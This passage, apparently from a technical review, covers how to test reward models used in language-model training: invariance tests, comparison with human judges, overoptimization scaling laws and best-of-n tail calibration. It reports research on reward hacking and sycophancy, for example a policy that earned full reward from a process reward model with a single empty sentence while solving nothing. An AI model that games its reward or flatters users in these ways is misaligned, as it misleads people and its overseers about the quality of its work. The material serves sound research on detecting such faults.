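$$V_k\,\Delta k + V_s\,\Delta s = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_k\,\Delta k + R_s\,\Delta s = 0$$

where $V_k$ is the gain from one more effect, $V_s$ is the gain from one more word of padding, and $R_k$ and $R_s$ are the corresponding rewards. If none of the four is zero, both equations hold only if

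$$\frac{R_k}{R_s} = \frac{V_k}{V_s}$$

The invariance test now tests trade-off rates. It works for constitutive features because the two answers also differ in a second feature. It doesn't need a common scale, because two equal scores stay equal when a developer multiplies every reward by ten.

Like other invariance tests, compensated pairs need an order test beside them. Even a reward model that exactly reversed the judges' preferences would pass.

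Confirming that a gain is close to zero takes many judges. If 100 judges split evenly, the 95% interval for the gain is still about 0.39 either side of zero, and narrowing it to 0.1 would take about 1,500 judges. People are also least consistent when they find two answers almost equally good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on pairs where one answer had seemed much better.

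An even split may also come from two groups with firm and opposite views. If half the patients want a full explanation and half want a bare list, giving both the same score matches the average preference but not any patient's preference.

Political scientists estimate trade-offs more cheaply with conjoint experiments, which randomly vary several attributes of each option and ask people to choose. A tester could likewise vary the number of effects, the padding and the hedging. But language models don't yet seem a safe replacement for human respondents. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) replicated six published studies by giving models each real respondent's demographic details and the options that person had seen. The models often reproduced the overall popularity of each attribute, but did poorly on combinations of attributes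 and on effect sizes. The researchers deliberately used inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o mini, so stronger ones might do better.

### Five features compared with human choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the matching criterion to five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They prepared 100 questions for each feature. The sycophancy questions stated an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the vagueness questions were about language-processing research. GPT-4o wrote the answers and used RATE's double rewriting to produce pairs in which one answer had more of the feature.

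Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. Paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the features. Three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed expertise, so their expectations may have influenced the result.

For pair $i$, let $\Delta r_i$ be the reward for the answer with more of the feature minus the reward for the other, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority preferred the answer with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. Write $\mathbb{I}$ for an indicator that is 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The two measures are

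$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(\Delta r_i > 0) \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{I}(\Delta r_i > 0) - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Bharadwaj and colleagues say that miscalibration should ideally be zero and that skew should be close to the human skew, which needn't be 50%.

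They tested four reward models trained on the same open dataset, and averaged the results:

- The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs. The human majority preferred it in 33.7%.
- They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. This skew is below 50%, so a test that looked only for a preference for jargon would have passed them.
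- They preferred the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half.
- They preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about equally often. Miscalibration was only 12.6%.
- They preferred the more sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of pairs.

The two standards differ most clearly on structured answers. An invariance test would count the 89.5% preference for them as the worst fault of the five, while the matching criterion finds almost nothing wrong. *DynaCF* applies the stricter standard and treats any change in reward after a surface edit as instability, even one that people would endorse.

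Across the five features, the presence of more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices. The signs differ, so the reward models were not simply exaggerating a human preference, at least on average.

Some of the preferences may have come from the training data. Raters chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the training pairs where only one answer used it, and the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one was structured. Jargon may have accompanied better answers in that data, whereas the rewritten pairs added jargon without improving the answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs between the answers.

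Skew and miscalibration depend only on which response is preferred, not on how strongly. In the drug example, the reward model scores C above A and most judges prefer C, so this pair adds nothing to miscalibration even though the reward is 0.25 too small. Detecting such errors requires knowing what share of judges prefer each response, not just which one the majority prefers.

### What retraining changed

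Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on new pairs. For each pair, they added the unwanted feature to a rejected answer and labelled the original chosen answer as better. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

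| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Miscalibration clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness. It rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which could be chance but is what one would expect from this training. The reward models already preferred structured answers about as often as people did, so any training against structure would move them further from the human rate.

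In every new pair, the answer with the added feature loses, whereas people preferred the longer answer in a third of the length pairs. The method therefore doesn't aim to match the human rate for any feature, and how close the model's final skew comes to that of people depends on how much of this training it receives. *RewardExplainer* also adds suspect features to rejected answers, but it keeps a pair only if the chosen answer is still substantively better, so its labels should be right even if people would accept some of the feature.

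### Matching averages and disagreeing on cases

The sycophancy result is possible because two judges can favor a feature equally often but in different cases. Suppose one patient asks for a full explanation of a drug and another needs a quick answer in an emergency. Judges prefer the long answer for the first patient and the short one for the second. A reward model with the opposite preferences would also choose the long answer half the time, so its average would match the judges' even though it was wrong in both cases.

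If a reward model prefers the answer with the feature in a share $a$ of pairs and people do so in a share $b$, the share $D$ of pairs on which they disagree can lie anywhere in the range

$$|a - b| \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(a + b,\; 2 - a - b)$$

When both shares are 50%, the figure can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Independent choices would give 50%, so the 40.6% for sycophancy is only modestly better than chance. Hung and colleagues found the same pattern in their conjoint experiments, where models that reproduced average weights still failed to reproduce individual choices.

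However, inconsistent human labels can also produce disagreement on individual cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how well the three judges agreed on each pair, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three judges who chose between the answers at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75% on average. The actual figures, after removing pairs with no winner, were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Judges could also vote for a tie, which lowers the score expected from chance, but these labels are clearly weak evidence of whether the longer or more agreeable answer was better in a particular pair, and even a perfect reward model might have disagreed with many of them.

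The difference in length skew, 60.1% against 33.7%, is more trustworthy because random errors partly cancel across 100 pairs. The vagueness labels are also more reliable, with an agreement score of 85.7%. Testers who want to match individual cases should collect more judgements per pair and measure how often a second panel would reverse the first's verdict.

### Judges who share the fault

The main objection to the matching criterion is that people make mistakes too. If padding or a confident tone sways the judges, a reward model that matches them has learned the same weakness. This is a milder form of the circularity problem from the section on certifying quality, because the judges now decide how much a feature is worth instead of certifying that two responses are equally good.

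In an early demonstration, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of the errors when the answers were assertive. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more.

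Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness. As Hosking and colleagues note, the correlation doesn't show which caused which. In a separate experiment, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did.

Recent studies of sycophancy have had similar results. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in two experiments rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it had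 given the most useful advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions to create several assistants, then challenged their answers to factual questions. The assistant told to put accuracy before agreement stayed accurate 81.9% of the time when challenged, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic version. Nearly 400 people then used these assistants to discuss policy or improve an email, and rated the accurate one as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

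These ratings are partly reasonable. It makes sense to want respect, and the participants weren't asking the factual questions on which the assistants differed so much. Their final emails were about equally good whichever assistant they used. But such ratings are a poor standard for designers who want accuracy under pressure.

The objection limits what a match between the reward and people's judgments can establish, but a mismatch still reveals faults that the judges don't share. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred jargon in only a fifth of pairs, so their taste can't explain why reward models preferred it in almost half. Saito and colleagues accepted the limit because they considered it irrelevant whether the longer answers were actually more helpful when a model only has to replace human raters.

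### Judges with more information

Better-informed judges could set the standard instead. They could read the drug's leaflet before choosing, or learn what happened to patients who relied on each answer. This standard would be closer to an endorsed sensitivity, which assumes full understanding.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of showing outcomes. A chatbot advised simulated customers who couldn't see the products' features for themselves. Let $s$ be the true situation and $U(s)$ the customer's expected benefit in it. A customer who rates the advice immediately is estimating

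$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation. The chatbot can raise this estimate by making $b$ too optimistic. With hindsight, the rating depends on an outcome drawn from a separate prediction that the chatbot's words don't influence, so exaggeration no longer pays.

When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. One trained model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. Training on ratings given after a simulated purchase, the hindsight method, raised both satisfaction and benefit. A language model played the customers and supplied the training feedback, but the hindsight method also did better in a study with human participants.

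This kind of information is often slow or difficult to get. A customer can discover a television's resolution in a day, but a patient might take a drug for months before learning whether the fifth side effect mattered. Simulating outcomes is faster, but someone must check that the simulation is accurate. Asking experts is faster still, but a pharmacist may see no value in an explanation that a patient needs. The ideal judge for the drug answers would know the leaflet's contents and still read the answers as a patient does.

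Asking people to reflect on their reasons may not help. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the factors people said made them want help with the factors that correlated with their choices. People ranked urgency as most important, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort a task required had the strongest correlation, at 0.597, though people gave it only a middling rank. Testers should therefore ask informed judges to choose between answers instead of asking them how much padding or completeness ought to count. People may still endorse their stated priorities over their actual habits, in which case designers have to decide which to follow.

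People may sometimes have no settled preference for reflection to uncover. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a view on the spot, or give an answer without having one. In one dataset, removing the least consistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on whether a prompt was harmful. Keeping only consistent raters doesn't fully solve the problem, since one may reliably read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be more stable when one answer is clearly better. The standard is therefore firmer for completeness in the drug answers than for courtesy or reassurance, where the result may depend on who the judges are and what they are told.

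Testers can limit the cost by consulting informed judges on a small sample and using them to split the excess reward in two. Write $g_{\text{ord}}$ for the gain according to ordinary judges and $g_{\text{inf}}$ for the gain according to informed ones. Then

$$\Delta r - g_{\text{inf}} = (\Delta r - g_{\text{ord}}) + (g_{\text{ord}} - g_{\text{inf}})$$

The first part is the error the reward model adds, and the second is the error it would inherit by matching ordinary judges. The split makes sense only if both panels are about equally consistent, because a careless panel's gains shrink towards zero.

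Suppose a drug doesn't cause hair loss, and a reward model scores "it causes hair loss" 0.50 above "I think it causes hair loss". If 60% of ordinary judges prefer the confident version, but only 25% of judges who have read the leaflet do, the gain is 0.41 for the first group and −1.10 for the second. The excess reward is then 1.60, of which the reward model added about 0.10. More comparisons from ordinary judges could correct only that 0.10. To correct the rest, the developers would need labels from people who can check the claim.

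## What optimizing against the reward reveals

The tests so far all use answers that a tester chose or had a language model rewrite. A policy trained for high reward may write answers that no tester thought of. Developers can look for these by training a policy against the reward model, or by using the reward model to select answers, and then checking how the answers changed.

The diagnostic has three parts:

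1. Raise the optimization pressure in stages, for example by training for longer, or by selecting the best of 4, then 16, then 64 answers.
2. At each stage, record the average reward and the features of the answers, such as their length and how often they hedge.
3. At each stage, measure response quality without using the reward model.

Designers have no reason yet to object to longer answers if quality rises along with length and reward. But if quality levels off or falls while length and reward keep rising, the reward model is probably over-rewarding length or something that comes with it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which a revised prompt that used an automatic judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

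Optimizing against the reward, like comparing it with human judgements, doesn't require an edit that changes only the feature being studied. It can also reveal features that nobody had thought to test. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that creative-writing policies trained on human preferences often append a long explanation of how well the piece meets the request, even when the piece doesn't meet it.

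### A reward that passes small tests

Let $x$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose that quality and reward are

$$Q = 4x - x^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = 5x - x^2$$

Extra words help the reader until a response reaches 200 words, and get in the way after that. The table also includes a second reward model, which rewards length more.

| Words | Quality | Reward $5x - x^2$ | Reward $8x - x^2$ |
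|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 150 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 9.75 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| 250 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 13.75 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

When a tester lengthens an answer from 100 to 150 words, its quality rises, and so do the rewards from both reward models. Both models therefore pass a test that checks only whether they rank the better answer higher. Comparing the size of the gains would show that the rewards rise too fast, but only if the tester had put reward and quality on the same scale.

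Optimization shows the difference between the two models. A policy trained fully on $5x - x^2$ writes 250 words, which is 50 too many, but the response is no worse than one of 150 words. A policy trained on $8x - x^2$ writes 400 words, and quality at that length is zero.

More generally, if the reward is $(4 + b)x - x^2$, it peaks at $x = 2 + b/2$, and the answers there fall short of the best possible quality by

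$$\frac{b^2}{4}$$

The loss is 0.25 when $b = 1$ and 4 when $b = 4$. Quadrupling the excess reward for length makes the loss sixteen times as large, so designers can tolerate a small excess much more easily than a large one.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored them.

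They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers under the new policy with those under the starting one. Selecting the best of $n$ answers gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the change in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

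where RL stands for reinforcement learning and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The $\alpha$ term describes the early benefit and the $\beta$ term the harm that builds up later. With best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers proposed this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Length is their main example of what goes wrong. Longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers beyond the lengths at which this was true. This happens in the worked example. Alternatively, length and quality may have a common cause, such as how informative the answer is. The policy then adds words without adding information, as with the padding in B.

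The experiment can reveal only how the smaller reward model differs from the gold model. If the gold model itself rewarded padding, a policy that learned to pad would appear to improve. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

Later researchers found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

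Gao and colleagues also found no clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization can gain little and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. This limit rises very slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the tested range, increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

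They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the formula fitted well both for best-of-n selection and for a method that reweights sampled answers by their reward. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### How much of the gain comes from length

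A falling quality curve doesn't show which feature is responsible. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined length. They trained policies on the datasets WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). To find the share of the reward gain that didn't come from writing longer answers, they grouped the answers into narrow bands of length and compared the average reward before and after training within each band.

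They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. The last two columns show how often language-model judges preferred each trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Dataset | Average length before and after ordinary training | Reward gain at equal length | Win rate, ordinary reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
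|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

For WebGPT, the 98% of the reward gain attributed to length could reflect added information rather than padding. If training changed a policy's answers from A to C in the drug example, this method would attribute the whole gain to length, even though C names two more side effects. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative, and that their judges may share the preference for length.

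Singhal and colleagues' results show that training for length also changed something else that the judges liked. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length-only reward wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens on average but won only 48%. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the policy reached the target length by being more descriptive.

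### Small edits and training on the same kind of reward model

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. It compared small edits with full training.

GPT-4o made the small edits by rephrasing solutions, changing how wordy they were or reordering the text within a step. The two models tested, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, each had 7 billion parameters. Nearly all the scores moved by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average change for each kind of edit was between −0.01 and −0.04. By this standard, neither model was very sensitive to style. Both did less well on edits that damaged the reasoning. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Skywork model's score by only 0.15 on average.

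The researchers then trained a small policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%.

With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model is trained to find the first mistake, and a solution's reward is the lowest score of any of its steps, so a lone sentence that makes no mathematical claim can get a high reward because it contains no mistake.

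The Qwen comparison is cleaner because the same reward model passed the style test and then failed in training. For Skywork, the researchers tested edits on the larger model but trained against the smaller one, which might have done worse on the edits too.

To find out what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its answers to problems from the following year's competition.

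| Answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of this, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style. The exact share is uncertain because the comparison doesn't include rephrased answers from before training. If rephrasing slightly lowers the scores of those answers too, learned style accounts for less than 43%.

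They call the other 57% of the gain the content component. Accuracy stayed near zero on the training problems, so this doesn't mean that the gain came from better mathematics. Rephrasing changes the wording but keeps the number of steps, the choice of method and the wrong results. The reward model may have been responding to elaborate but flawed working, which Tiwari and colleagues say the Skywork model encourages. When part of a reward remains after an edit, testers learn only that the edit didn't remove its cause.

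The experiment also suggests a simple improvement to ordinary invariance tests, which is to repeat the edits on answers that a policy writes after being trained against the reward model. Rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by an average of only 0.02 on ordinary solutions, but it lowered the smaller model's scores by 0.169 on solutions from a policy trained against it. Part of the difference may be due to the size of the reward model, but answers written after training are still more likely to contain whatever the reward model scores too highly.

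### Features that grow for other reasons

The diagnostic can produce false positives, in which a feature grows although the reward model doesn't favour it. One possible cause is the training algorithm. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO divides each answer's effect on training by the answer's length. A wrong 400-token answer therefore receives a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong 100-token answer does, so the policy can learn to make its wrong answers longer even if the reward depends only on the final result.

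Correct answers tend to get shorter instead, because short ones receive more reinforcement per token. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the two effects roughly balance in GRPO but matter more in GSPO, a related method.

This also complicates the earlier results on length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found a similar bias in several open implementations of PPO, the algorithm that Singhal and colleagues used, and cites the software library they relied on. Some of the growth in length they observed may therefore have come from the software. The reward model probably still had a large influence, because its scores on WebGPT correlated with length at 0.72. Testers can check by training the same policy with the same software on a reward that ignores length and measuring how much of the growth remains.

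Optimization can also make a feature more common because it accompanies something the reward model rightly favours. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that this can happen even under reward models that don't favour the feature itself, if the policy's better answers tend to have it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a condition for the direction of such changes. Under light optimization pressure, agreement with the user becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with the reward among the starting policy's answers. The same reasoning applies to any feature $F$. From the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the average change is approximately

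$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[F] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[F] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(F, r)$$

when $\beta$ is large. The covariance doesn't depend on why the feature and the reward go together.

Suppose a reward model scores answers only by how many side effects they name. Half of a policy's answers name five and half name three. Bullets appear in 80% of the five-effect answers and 20% of the three-effect answers, so half of all answers have them. Best-of-four selection returns a five-effect answer unless all four samples name only three, so it does so 94% of the time. The share of selected answers with bullets then rises from 50% to 76%, although bullets don't affect the reward.

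In this case, the tester could add or remove the bullets and confirm that the score stays the same. If no edit can isolate a feature, the tester can instead compare answers that name the same number of effects, provided that some have the feature and some don't.

Rising quality can be misleading too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained models with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on a standard mathematics test, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

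Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Others attribute the effect to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens behaviors the model already has.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model on the same answers with the same random rewards and got different outcomes, so the starting policy affects the result. A tester who sees quality rise with reward should therefore repeat the training from the same starting policy with random rewards, and credit the reward model only with improvement beyond what the random rewards produce.

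### Faults that the diagnostic misses

A false negative occurs when the reward model has a fault but measured quality keeps rising. This can happen if the quality measure shares the fault, for example if the judges also like padding or mistake a confident tone for evidence.

Tiwari and colleagues avoided this problem by checking final answers against known solutions, although this measures only correctness. Wahi recommends that researchers state what their independent metric measures.

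The starting policy can also hide a fault in a reward model. In the worked example, suppose a policy's answers all have between 50 and 150 words. Under either reward, best-of-n selection favours the longest answers, which are also the best available, so both reward models look faultless however large $n$ is. Reinforcement learning could lengthen the answers beyond 150 words, but it can't teach a policy to exploit an error that the policy never triggers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting faulty rewards even after researchers primed it to do so, whereas Qwen models of similar size did not.

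Different training algorithms can give different results for the same reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images and should refuse risky requests. In one stress test, the reward was 5 points for a particular refusal phrase and −1 for any other response. The table shows the share of responses that a larger model judged to be exploiting the reward.

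| Algorithm | 2-billion-parameter policy | 8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% |

The ranges for RLOO and GRPO cover all the policy sizes tested. A tester who used only DAPO would judge this reward very differently with a small policy than with a larger one.

Yao and colleagues also propose a way to separate faults that training created from those the policy already had. They compare the failure rate among all responses with the rate among responses whose reward rose during training. If the second rate is higher, the gains in reward are concentrated on failures. The second rate was higher in several of their settings, which suggests that training had encouraged the failures.

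Moving the policy the same distance from its starting point doesn't make different optimization methods comparable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve answers and to overoptimize them. Wahi adds that a policy can move a long way without encountering an error in the reward model, or exploit one while changing very little. Designers should therefore run the diagnostic with the starting policy and algorithm they plan to use.

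### Checking the highest-scoring answers

With best-of-n selection, testers can predict the effect of optimization without training anything. They need a set of answers to each prompt, with a reward and a quality label for each answer. Rank the answers to a prompt by reward, and let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let $q(u)$ be the average quality of answers at that position. The expected quality of the selected answer is then

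$$V_n = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ gives more weight to the top of the ranking as $n$ grows. At $n = 64$, the selected answer comes from the top 1% about 47% of the time. A fault confined to the top 1% would hardly change a reward model's average accuracy but would affect nearly half of the selected answers.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls the relation between high scores and true quality "tail calibration". It proves that $V_n$ can fall as $n$ grows only if $q(u)$ falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring answers are worse on average in some part of the ranking. How close that part is to the top determines how large $n$ must be before $V_n$ starts to fall.

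The worked example shows how this depends on the policy. The table gives the expected quality of the selected answer if a policy's answers are spread evenly over a range of lengths.

| $n$ | Reward $5x - x^2$, 100–250 words | Reward $5x - x^2$, 100–400 words | Reward $8x - x^2$, 100–400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.38 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 3.90 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| 16 | 3.82 | 3.74 | 0.65 |
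| 64 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 0.18 |

The reward $5x - x^2$ has the same excess in the first two columns. When the policy writes 100 to 250 words, quality peaks and then declines, so the diagnostic detects the fault. When the policy also writes much longer answers, selection mainly removes the worst of them, and quality never falls. Quality still ends at 3.75 instead of the possible 4, but a tester looking only for a decline would miss this shortfall.

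Random errors can also cause a decline. Gui and colleagues consider a reward that equals true quality plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, a larger $n$ never makes the selected answers worse. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and the selected answers eventually become no better than a random choice.

Such failures were uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-ranked eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at $n = 2$ and was 5.9 percentage points lower at $n = 32$. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, selecting among several programs was worse than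 picking one at random.

They then used half of the data to choose a limit on $n$ and the other half to test whether the limit helped. It clearly helped in nine of 130 trials. Tail calibration predicted these cases with an AUROC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy with 0.972, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike ranking accuracy, tail calibration also indicates which values of $n$ are risky.

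Testers can use the same data to look for the features responsible. If the highest-scoring eighth of answers about a drug contain more padding than the rest but list no more real side effects, the reward model is probably overvaluing padding. This method requires quality labels for the highest-scoring answers, which may be expensive for tasks that a program can't check. The results don't extend beyond the number of answers collected. A reward model that selects well from 32 answers may still select badly from 1,000, because a fault among the top 0.1% would rarely appear in the smaller set.

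## Editing the reward model's internal representation instead of the text

A tester who can't lengthen an answer without adding information could try changing the reward model instead of the answer. A reward model turns the text into a list of numbers, called activations, before it computes a score. If one pattern in these numbers tracks length and another tracks completeness, the tester could delete the first, keep the second and score the same text again.

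### Finding a direction and removing it

Fein and colleagues tried this on the five reward models whose length and uncertainty results appear in earlier sections. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect answers to the same questions with and without the feature. For length, they used verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems. For uncertainty, they used the same answer with and without a hedge.
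2. Run each answer through the reward model and record the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at its last token, just before the final layer that produces the score.
3. Average the activations of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$.
4. Remove the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{p}$.
5. Compute the score from what remains.

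The third and fourth steps are

$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ are the averages with and without the feature. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely, and a smaller value removes part of it.

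In most reward models the final layer, or reward head, is a weighted sum, $r = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$. The new score is then

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the pattern appears in this answer, and the second measures how much weight the reward head gives it. If the second bracket is zero, the edit doesn't change the score. Changing the head's weights to $\mathbf{w} - \alpha(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})\mathbf{p}$ would give the same scores, so a developer can edit the weights once instead of editing the activations for every answer.

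An internal edit can also create combinations of properties that no text could have. No answer can explain five side effects in 18 words each and total 54 words, but a tester could in principle feed activations to the reward head that combine the patterns for all three properties. The score would show how the head combines its inputs, but it would not apply to any possible answer.

### Which biases the projection removed

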